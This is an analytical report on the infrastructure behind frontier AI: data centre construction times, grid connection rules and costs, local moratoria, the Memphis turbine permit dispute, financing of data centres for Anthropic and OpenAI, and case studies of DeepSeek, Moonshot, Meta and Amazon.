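Epoch AI measures construction time using satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts from when land clearing or building work becomes visible to when the whole facility, including cooling, can draw one gigawatt. The table combines these construction times with forecasts from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* and a projection for Colossus 2 that Quartz (2026) reported.

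| Site | Size | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | About 300 megawatts | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1 gigawatt | 12 months (projected) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | About 2 years (planned) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Over 1.5 gigawatts | 4 to 5 years (forecast) |

Abilene seems to have finished close to its schedule. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, Oracle said in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings were ready, and Epoch AI estimates that the other two came online around 1 November. Epoch AI's construction times exclude zoning, permits and any grid study done before construction, so a newcomer's total wait would be longer. They also cover only projects that went ahead, which probably makes building look easier than it is.

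Elsewhere, delays are common. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that developers planned at least 16 gigawatts worldwide for 2026 but had only 5 gigawatts under construction early that year. Satellite images from April showed early building work on only one plot of a 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in late 2026. The companies deny any delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026).

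In crowded markets, the wait for a grid connection is much longer than construction. Archdesk (2026), citing the property firm JLL, estimates the wait for a new 50-megawatt facility, a twentieth the size of a gigawatt campus, at about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam. Waits in northern Virginia also last years. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, in the same region, voted to pause new applications, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A developer can still reach gigawatt scale in two years, but only by choosing a place with spare power or supplying its own.

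### Who pays for the grid

If a utility adds the cost of new lines to all its customers' rates, households subsidise the data centre. Fortune (2026) quotes one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who complained: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility."

Regulators and grid operators are trying to prevent this through contracts. Staff at the Texas utility commission proposed a standard agreement in November 2026 under which a large customer would pay the full cost of its own connection and a nonrefundable contribution towards transmission. SPP, another regional grid operator, would spread upgrade costs across its region only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). If a one-gigawatt data centre needed $300 million of upgrades, the region would share $25 million and the data centre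 would pay the other $275 million. New England's operator wants an exit fee so that others don't have to pay for projects that developers abandon.

The cost of a new power plant is harder to charge to a particular customer because the plant serves the whole grid. PJM's July 2026 auction to reserve generating capacity for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM planned to buy the missing capacity separately, on commitments of up to 15 years at an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that maximum price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year. On 29 September the federal regulator approved much of the plan but suspended it for five months because PJM's method of dividing the cost might leave out large data centres already in its forecasts, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

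The US Department of Energy then urged PJM to protect existing customers. It cited the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise that large loads, rather than households, will pay for the generation and infrastructure those loads need. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that at least seven utility companies in PJM's area have signed, including Dominion, Exelon and American Electric Power. The pledge does not specify how to determine which data centre caused which cost. PJM promised a new proposal on that by the end of October.

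### The FERC orders of June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, while states decide where customers may build and what they pay for retail service. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting large customers faster. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, which do not include ERCOT, to justify its existing rules or propose better ones.

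FERC's six show cause orders cover the application and study process, protection for other customers, data centres beside power plants, flexible service, and joint studies of generators and nearby loads. The orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). Energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) think this approach shields FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority.

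Those limits on authority soon affected PJM. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

The grid operators filed most of their answers in mid-November. PJM expects to accept the first applications under its 12-month process in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive around the end of 2028, and any upgrades would be built after that. Developers could connect sooner by choosing interim or non-firm service, which would require them to cut their demand within five minutes when told to. A customer that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

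Flexible grid connections, under which Epoch AI describes data centres reducing their load for 1% to 5% of the time, can be worthwhile for an AI developer. Capital costs at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site are about $7.6 billion a year, so shutting it down for 5% of the year would waste about $0.4 billion. Waiting a year for a connection with the chips already delivered would waste all $7.6 billion. Training is easier to interrupt than serving users, who expect an immediate answer, because it can stop and restart, as it does every day at Project Rainier.

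The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that the orders will work. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarises their view that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that FERC's traditional rules do not suit projects this large and risky. They expect developers to keep finding ways around the queue, such as off-grid power.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and make federal land available for them. But state and local officials still make most permit decisions on private land.

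### State and local refusals

Officials and residents have increasingly rejected data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter. Because the project count includes both cancellations and delays, it is better evidence of how common opposition has become than of how much computing capacity the country lost.

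In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while regulators write standards. Maine's legislature had passed a similar ban in April, but the governor vetoed it. New York's decision matters less to frontier developers than the Texas pauses, because few of the largest projects were heading to New York, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimates that about 300 large sites in Texas faced possible delays.

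In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41, of which 40 went in favour of new limits or requirements. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites Ballotpedia's count of 46 out of 47. In both counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Across the measures tallied in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues), 77% of about 266,000 votes favoured restrictions.

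Many of the measures were caps rather than bans, typically at 25 megawatts. That may leave room for a small commercial data centre, but a gigawatt campus is 40 times the limit. In Sunbury, Ohio, such a cap blocked a $2 billion Amazon project. Most of the votes took place in small communities, though, and a developer turned away by one town can look for another.

The elections for governor could have a wider effect. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, has promised an immediate moratorium after she takes office in January 2027. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also supports one. OpenAI's Abilene campus is in Texas, and the 4.25-gigawatt campus that Nvidia has partly guaranteed is in Ohio. Many states' laws protect projects already approved, so a moratorium would probably hurt later projects more than these two.

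### Gas turbines near Memphis

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site if it can find turbines, which are scarce. Abbott's grid pause did not cover data centres that supply their own power. The developer still needs an air permit, and the dispute over Colossus 2 concerns a company starting its turbines without one.

The data centre is in South Memphis, Tennessee, but the turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators held a public hearing in February 2026 with only a few days' notice, according to The Law Reporters' *NAACP Sues Musk's xAI, Alleging Illegal Operation of Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. Three weeks later, on 10 March, they approved a permit for 41 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local organisations, called the speed "absurd" and appealed, arguing that the permit relied on faulty data,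 according to its timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

On 14 April the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over 27 turbines that it says the company was running without a permit. Its lawyers estimate that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tonnes of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, about 17 times the Title V threshold. The nearby community is predominantly Black, and Memphis residents who breathe the air cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who regulate the plant. The residents' lawyers argue that xAI did not notify neighbours or let them comment before it installed the turbines.

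xAI's best legal argument is that the Clean Air Act makes some exceptions for mobile equipment. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) suggests that xAI could also call the plant temporary. The regulators' approval of the larger permit helps xAI's case too, since they evidently thought a gas plant on the site could meet the law. Generating its own electricity also lets xAI avoid competing with households for grid power. But the NAACP points out that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long. Its lawyers at Earthjustice add that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they run.

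The NAACP asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). At Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, capital alone costs about $21 million a day, whether or not the chips have power. Even if a court fined xAI separately for each of the 27 turbines, the penalty would be about $3.4 million a day, a sixth of that cost. A company that expects nothing worse than a fine therefore has a strong reason to build first and apply for permits later. In May the NAACP asked for a court order to switch the turbines off, which would be far more costly. The order would also threaten Anthropic, which rents capacity at Colossus 2.

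By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Who gains when approval is slow

Critics of permits see them mainly as delay. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) argues that Hochul's moratorium gives the state time to create "a convoluted regulatory regime", in which developers would have to pay into several funds and might have to bring new clean energy. A company that finished its data centre before the rules took effect would face none of those conditions. According to National Law Review's analysis of the ballot measures, sites that already have approvals and power face less new competition and may command higher rents, so their owners can benefit from a moratorium even if they campaigned against it.

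Supporters see permits as the only point at which residents and ratepayers have any power over a project. Experience in Texas lends them support, because companies there disclosed more when grid approval depended on it. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the state's utility commission asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use and got answers from only 28. After Abbott made grid approval depend on disclosure, ERCOT received responses for 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The questions and the groups surveyed were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

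Both accounts can be right, because the review that gives neighbours a hearing also protects developers that have already passed it. Slow approval favours developers with cash and several sites. A hyperscaler can wait in many queues at once and move its chips to whichever site opens first. SpaceX, which can pay for its own power plants, appears to have received the first Texas data centre permit after the pause, for a $24 billion project at Starbase.

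Large developers do not always succeed, as Amazon found in Sunbury. Stricter rules for entering the grid connection queue can also help a serious newcomer that can afford the deposits, because they remove speculative projects ahead of it. A newcomer with one site and a fixed delivery date for its chips has the most to lose from a delay. It can instead rent space that is already connected to the grid, but each new restriction on building raises the rent.

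## Getting lenders, suppliers, builders and regulators to commit together

A developer with money, a place in the chip queue and a promising site still depends on lenders, a chip maker, a utility, a construction firm and several public agencies, any of which can refuse. Institutional coordination means getting independent organisations to make commitments that depend on one another and to meet them on compatible dates.

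Coordination differs from wealth because a rich company can offer better terms but cannot order a utility to finish a substation. It also differs from project management, which directs people who have already agreed to do the work. TeraWulf (2026), an American data centre developer, reports that it has hired the engineering firm Fluor to build three buildings in Kentucky. Keeping Fluor's crews on schedule is project management, whereas persuading Anthropic to lease the site and Google to support the loan for it was coordination, because either could have declined. Lobbying tries to change what officials decide, but a company can coordinate well by arranging its other commitments around the existing permit process.

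### Who commits first?

Each party to a data centre would like the others to sign before it does. Lenders want a long lease from a tenant that can pay. The tenant wants a delivery date before it signs. The developer cannot name a date until the utility promises power, and the utility wants a deposit and proof that the developer controls the site. Texas law also makes applicants pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, according to Kern. The chip maker asks for a prepayment, which the tenant may have to borrow.

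Project Matador, a campus that the developer Fermi is planning near Amarillo, Texas, got stuck in this circle. In August 2026 the cloud company TensorWave signed a preliminary lease for up to 650 megawatts, which the chip designer AMD was to back with its credit. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* (2026) reports that the two sides missed the deadline to complete the lease, which left Fermi without a tenant. An unnamed hyperscaler interested in 600 megawatts then agreed to advance $200 million before signing a lease, partly to bring electricity to the site. That is about 1% of what 600 megawatts of computing capacity would cost by Epoch AI's estimate, so a hyperscaler could afford to commit first.

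The parties can also sign promises that take effect only when the others have kept theirs, so that nobody has to risk much alone. Regulators cannot join this arrangement, because an agency may not trade a permit for a lease. The developer therefore has to wait for the permit or start building without it. At Stargate Frontier, OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, construction was well under way while the gas plant's permit covered only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. The state approved 2,582 megawatts in November 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. If the state had refused, the owners would have had buildings they could not fully power.

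### Complements, weak links and hold-up

Chips, buildings and power are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the others. In the simplest model, a site's usable capacity is the smallest of three amounts, all measured in megawatts:

*usable capacity = min(chips housed, buildings finished, power connected)*

A company with chips that need 400 megawatts, buildings for 300 and a grid connection for 200 can run only 200 megawatts of chips. Spending another billion dollars on chips would not increase that. A company with several sites is less constrained because it can move spare chips to another site.

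Delivery dates are uncertain, and the economist Michael Kremer provided a way to think about that. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because of one faulty kind of seal among thousands of components. In his model, production takes *n* tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the product:

*expected output = kᵅ × n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)*

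Here *k* is capital, *α* sets how much output rises with capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when nothing goes wrong. Each *q* is the share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. Because the *q*s multiply, a firm cannot make up for one unreliable worker by hiring two.

Suppose a data centre needs seven commitments: a loan, a permit, a grid connection, a building, transformers, cooling equipment and chips. If each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven arrive on time is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 70%.

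When a project depends on several commitments, a small drop in the reliability of each can greatly reduce the chance that it finishes on time. Goldman Sachs calculates that about 72% of scheduled data centre capacity has historically come online on time, but it expects only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 to do so (Goldman, 2026, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*). If each project needed seven independent commitments, a fall in the reliability of each from 95.4% to 90.6% would account for the whole decline.

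Real commitments are not independent, since one transformer shortage can delay both the substation and the backup power. For seven commitments that are each 90% likely to arrive on time, the chance that all of them do is about 48% if delays are independent and 90% if every delay has the same cause. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

Kremer also showed that reliable workers end up working together, because a firm gains most from a good worker, and will pay most for one, when its other workers are reliable too. He was writing about wages, but the logic extends to companies. A lender or builder with a good record gains most by working with others that have one, so a newcomer may be left with the partners that established developers passed over. In a version of the model with tasks done in sequence, the best workers take the later stages, where a mistake destroys more valuable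 work. Similarly, a power delay after chips have arrived costs far more than a zoning delay before anyone has ordered them.

The economist Oliver Williamson studied what happens after a company invests in something that is useful mainly to one partner. The company could choose among many partners before the contract, but now it depends on one, which can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up, and a company that expects it may refuse to invest. Long contracts reduce the danger, as does owning both sides of the deal. A data centre landlord faces hold-up once it has designed a building around one tenant's racks, and the tenant faces it once the racks are installed.

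*Profiting from Technological Innovation* (David Teece, 1986) argues that the profits from an invention often go to the owners of complementary assets, such as the factories and sales networks that the inventor needs. The British company EMI pioneered the CT scanner but lost the market to companies better placed to make, sell and service it. An AI model needs chips and sites with power to reach customers. In Teece's account, a developer can safely rent such assets while many companies offer them, but needs ownership or a close alliance when they are scarce and specialised.

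### Five data centres for Anthropic

Five separate projects are providing data centres for Anthropic's TPUs. Fluidstack, a neocloud, leases the data centres and supplies their capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists the debt that each project company has raised for construction.

| Project | Developer | Server power, megawatts | Debt, US$ billion | Debt per megawatt, US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
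| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.20 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.73 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.30 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 | 5.70 | 13.3 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.18 | 10.6 |

Lake Mariner is an example of how the commitments fit together. It is a former coal plant on Lake Ontario, in New York State, where TeraWulf was already mining Bitcoin. TeraWulf contributes the land, power connection and construction work, and has promised to pay to finish the buildings.

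Fluidstack contributes reliable rent. In August 2025 it signed three ten-year leases worth about $6.7 billion, and Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of its obligations, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt.

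The lenders contribute $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest, with the buildings as collateral. Interest on the full amount is about $248 million a year, while the original leases bring in an average of $670 million.

Google's guarantee for each building starts only when that building's lease starts. TeraWulf (2026) told investors that finishing the third building in early July brought $600 million of Google's support into effect. Until a building is finished, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to complete it. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the risk of construction delays helps explain the 7.75% rate, which is two percentage points more than lenders financing Anthropic's chips receive on the largest Broadcom-backed tranche.

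TeraWulf (2025) scheduled the Fluidstack leases for delivery in phases through 2026, but delivery is running late. At the end of September 2026 the campus had 102 megawatts in operation. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) attributes about 58 of them to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, which leaves just over 40 for Fluidstack, about 11% of its total. TeraWulf expected the fourth building to start earning rent in the fourth quarter and the fifth to begin opening in early 2027. Even if the whole fourth building is ready by the end of 2026, only about 56% of Fluidstack's capacity will have been delivered by then.

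TeraWulf is not solely responsible for the delay. Fluidstack asked for changes to the buildings and agreed to pay more rent for them. The two companies amended the leases to add capacity and set new dates, and TeraWulf now reports its progress against those dates.

Spreading the work over five developers limits the damage from one late site. A site opens on time only if every commitment behind it is met, but each site that opens adds capacity even if others are late. If each of the five sites had an independent 48% chance of being on time, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was, but less than a 3% chance that all five were. Hut 8 (2026) expects to deliver the first data hall at River Bend in the second quarter of 2027. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher has extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years.

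### Suppliers and in-house builders as coordinators

Google coordinated the five projects but did not build them or lend the construction money. Its promise to cover rent made Fluidstack an acceptable tenant to lenders, and Google benefits when developers install more TPUs. The arrangement has since become simpler. For the Kentucky campus, Anthropic signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease directly with TeraWulf, and Google still supports the financing.

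A supplier's credit does not make the other commitments arrive, however. AMD's support did not save the Fermi lease.

A company that builds data centres for its own use needs fewer agreements. It can order its own staff to work faster, and it has no landlord or tenant who could delay the project. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX each own one of the five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's database.

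SpaceX is the clearest evidence that in-house coordination is fast. It built one extension of Colossus 2 in about five months, while most builders take eight to 12, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, may help by supplying prefabricated mechanical and electrical parts. Even Google, which has its own data centres and chips, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for GPU access.

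SpaceX gets some of its speed by starting before it knows how it will power a building, but it can't control regulators. Colossus 2 has turbines that could generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but emissions rules will eventually limit their output to about 1.24 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Mississippi is letting it run the extra turbines until July 2027. Even with 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, SemiAnalysis expects a shortfall of about 300 megawatts, which batteries would have to help cover.

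### Stargate

Stargate is a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI, involving Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Seven American sites have a combined planned capacity of more than nine gigawatts, counting the power for each whole facility. The table combines the plans in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) with the latest estimates for two of the sites.

| Site | Builder | Planned, gigawatts | Operating, gigawatts | Planned completion |
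|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | 1.2 (November 2026) | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | 0 (July 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | 0 (April 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 | 0 (April 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | 0 (April 2026) | End of 2028 |
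| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | 0 (April 2026) | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 | 0 (April 2026) | Unknown |

About an eighth of the planned capacity was operating in November 2026, all of it at Abilene. Most of the other sites have two more years, so the low share does not mean they are late.

Outsiders can easily overestimate how much of a data center is running. In April 2026 Epoch AI first put Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved the estimate because a post by Oracle implied that only about 200 megawatts of servers were operating (*Changelog*, 2026). The same revision moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

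Abilene's builders reduced the weakest-link problem by working one building at a time. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), land clearing began in May 2024 and the first building became fully operational in September 2025. An existing 200-megawatt substation could power the first two buildings while a much larger one was still under construction, so chips could start running there before the site had power for all eight.

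The Stargate consortium is looser than its name suggests. OpenAI and Oracle planned 4.5 gigawatts of "Stargate sites" apparently without SoftBank and outside the joint venture, according to Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. OpenAI is the common tenant in largely separate deals, which makes plans easy to change, and in a shortage developers can soon find another tenant for a site with power. For example, OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same builder.

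### States as builders

A government can align more of the parties than any company can, because it may control the land, the permits and the electricity system. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest Gulf example. In May 2025 its president and President Trump unveiled a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi under an agreement between the two governments, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. As Zanon describes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), state bodies plan generation, the grid and demand together, so the developer does not have to queue behind speculative projects.

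The UAE still needed American chips, which required American permission. Maccioni (2025) reported that months after the announcement, the deal was still not final because of American security concerns about the UAE's ties to China.

War then disrupted the plan. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that planners are replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites across the country. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost. Work on the first phase continued, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that it "never stopped".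 In October the first 200 megawatts, which were due in 2026 and make up 4% of the campus's planned capacity, were almost finished.

China has tried to coordinate on a national scale. In 2022 its government designated eight computing hubs under the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which steers data centres towards western provinces with spare power. Chinese construction is fast enough that SemiAnalysis uses it as a benchmark for SpaceX. But Chinese media reported in 2025 that many new data centres were largely idle, and export controls keep the newest accelerators out of reach. Under the minimum formula, the Chinese state can expand buildings and power together, but its chips still limit usable frontier capacity.

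### Can anyone measure coordination?

A sceptic can object that "coordination" is just a label for whatever money fails to explain. Economists face a similar problem when they credit productivity with the growth that capital and labour cannot explain, a remainder that Moses Abramovitz called a measure of our ignorance. To answer this objection, an analyst has to measure coordination separately from its results and show that it predicts them.

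One possible measure is the share of capacity a developer delivers by the date it first promised. Goldman Sachs's historical figure of 72% provides a baseline, and Lake Mariner will reach 56% at best. The first date matters because a developer can make a late project appear on track by revising its schedule.

The share of announced capacity already operating is a worse measure, because new announcements lower it even when no project is delayed. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a ten-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Adding it to Stargate's total would cut the operating share from an eighth to about 6%. Speculative projects also inflate such totals. Goldman quotes the property economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who expects companies to build only 180 of the 565 gigawatts they are planning in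 the United States over the next decade.

Analysts could also measure how long finished inputs sit idle until the others are ready. No developer publishes its idle time, but the evidence behind Epoch AI's construction times gives rough dates for when a site's roof is finished, when its cooling equipment appears and when it starts operating. Companies define "operational" differently, however.

A third measure, which can be taken before construction ends, is how many of the necessary commitments a project has signed and how many depend on something still unsettled. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, complained that investors treat a place in a grid queue as if it were available power. He has a commercial interest in the distinction because he is selling sites with power contracts, but it is sound. An analyst could record whether each project has a tenant, a loan, a power contract and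 a permit, and then check whether projects with more of these open sooner than others of similar size and funding.

A shortage of transformers would delay well-coordinated projects too, so the comparison should cover projects in the same region and year. It should also count the burdens that a fast builder shifts to others. If SpaceX saved months by running turbines without a permit, as the NAACP alleges, its speed came partly from taking legal risks that other developers avoid. The sceptic would be right if well-funded projects opened equally late regardless of how many commitments they had signed beforehand.

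## Developers that test whether the conditions are necessary

Seven developers have tried to build frontier models with very different amounts of money, chips and land. Their results help show which of the five conditions (capital, cloud contracts, procurement, permission to build and connect, and institutional coordination) a developer can do without. This depends on whether the developer wants to build a better model than any rival's, match the best model some months later, or serve a frontier model to millions of users.

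The results of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Anthropic test whether the conditions are necessary, because each developer lacked at least one of them. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX met almost all of the conditions, so they can be used to test sufficiency instead.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025, DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released an open-weight reasoning model called R1, which anyone could download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words and word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. After reports that training had cost under $6 million, many investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January.

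Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains that the $5.576 million figure was the estimated compute cost of training V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1 by reinforcement learning took roughly another $294,000 of compute. The $5.576 million estimate excluded earlier research and experiments and, because it used a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion.

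American models cost far more by the same narrow measure. Stanford's AI Index, which Taboga cites, puts the compute for GPT-4 at $79 million and for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million. So DeepSeek did train V3 cheaply, but it benefited from what developers had learned in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, whose servers would draw less than three megawatts. A cluster that small fits in an ordinary data centre, so the company needed no new grid connection and no consortium of lenders. R1, which was built on V3, therefore weakens the claim that a developer needs a giant campus to match the frontier a few months later. It is weaker evidence against the need for capital, because somebody had already paid for the servers. It is also weak evidence about what reaching the frontier first requires, since OpenAI had shown four months earlier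 that reasoning models worked.

DeepSeek has since fallen further behind the leading American models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4, released in 2026, trailed them by about eight months. By then its price advantage was also modest. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

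### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. On release it ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

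Moonshot charged half as much per token for K3 as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needs more tokens to do the same work. It generated about 130 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running all the tests, along with each model's speed.

| Model | Price per million output tokens, US$ | Cost of running all the tests, US$ | Output tokens per second |
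|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 5,631 | 73 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 640 | 52 |

K3's cost advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from 50% to 29% on this measure, and K3 generates text at about half the speed. Taboga concludes that K3 offered "no clear economic advantage" over its frontier competitors. That conclusion is fair for a programmer waiting for an answer, but a company that processes documents overnight would still save 29%, and could save more with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model that cost about a quarter as much as K3 to test.

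K3 is better evidence about how much a developer with limited means can build. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, wrote that Moonshot was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic with "far, far fewer resources". Moonshot made no claim like DeepSeek's about K3's training cost, but estimates for an earlier model also suggest that it used fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion operations to train, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, almost six months after GPT-5 scored 150. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error.

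Moonshot then ran out of capacity to serve K3, and three days after the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights helps K3 spread because other companies can host it on their own chips, but serving the model still requires chips. K3 weakens the claim that a developer needs the leaders' resources to match them later, but supports the claim that it needs a great deal of compute to serve users.

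### Meta, Amazon and SpaceX

Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. However, outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips to choose which posts and adverts to show, so its AI researchers probably had less compute than OpenAI's.

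In July 2026 Interconnects ranked developers by their best public model and put Meta sixth, behind Moonshot and another Chinese company, Zhipu (also called Z.ai). That ranking is one writer's judgement, and Meta did better on Epoch AI's index. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Meta was close to the frontier but not leading it, despite its spending.

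Amazon spends even more, and none of its own models made the Interconnects list of eight. Amazon is a weak test, though, because it rents many of its chips to customers, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute its own model developers get. Amazon's main role in frontier AI is as a cloud provider to Anthropic and a shareholder in it.

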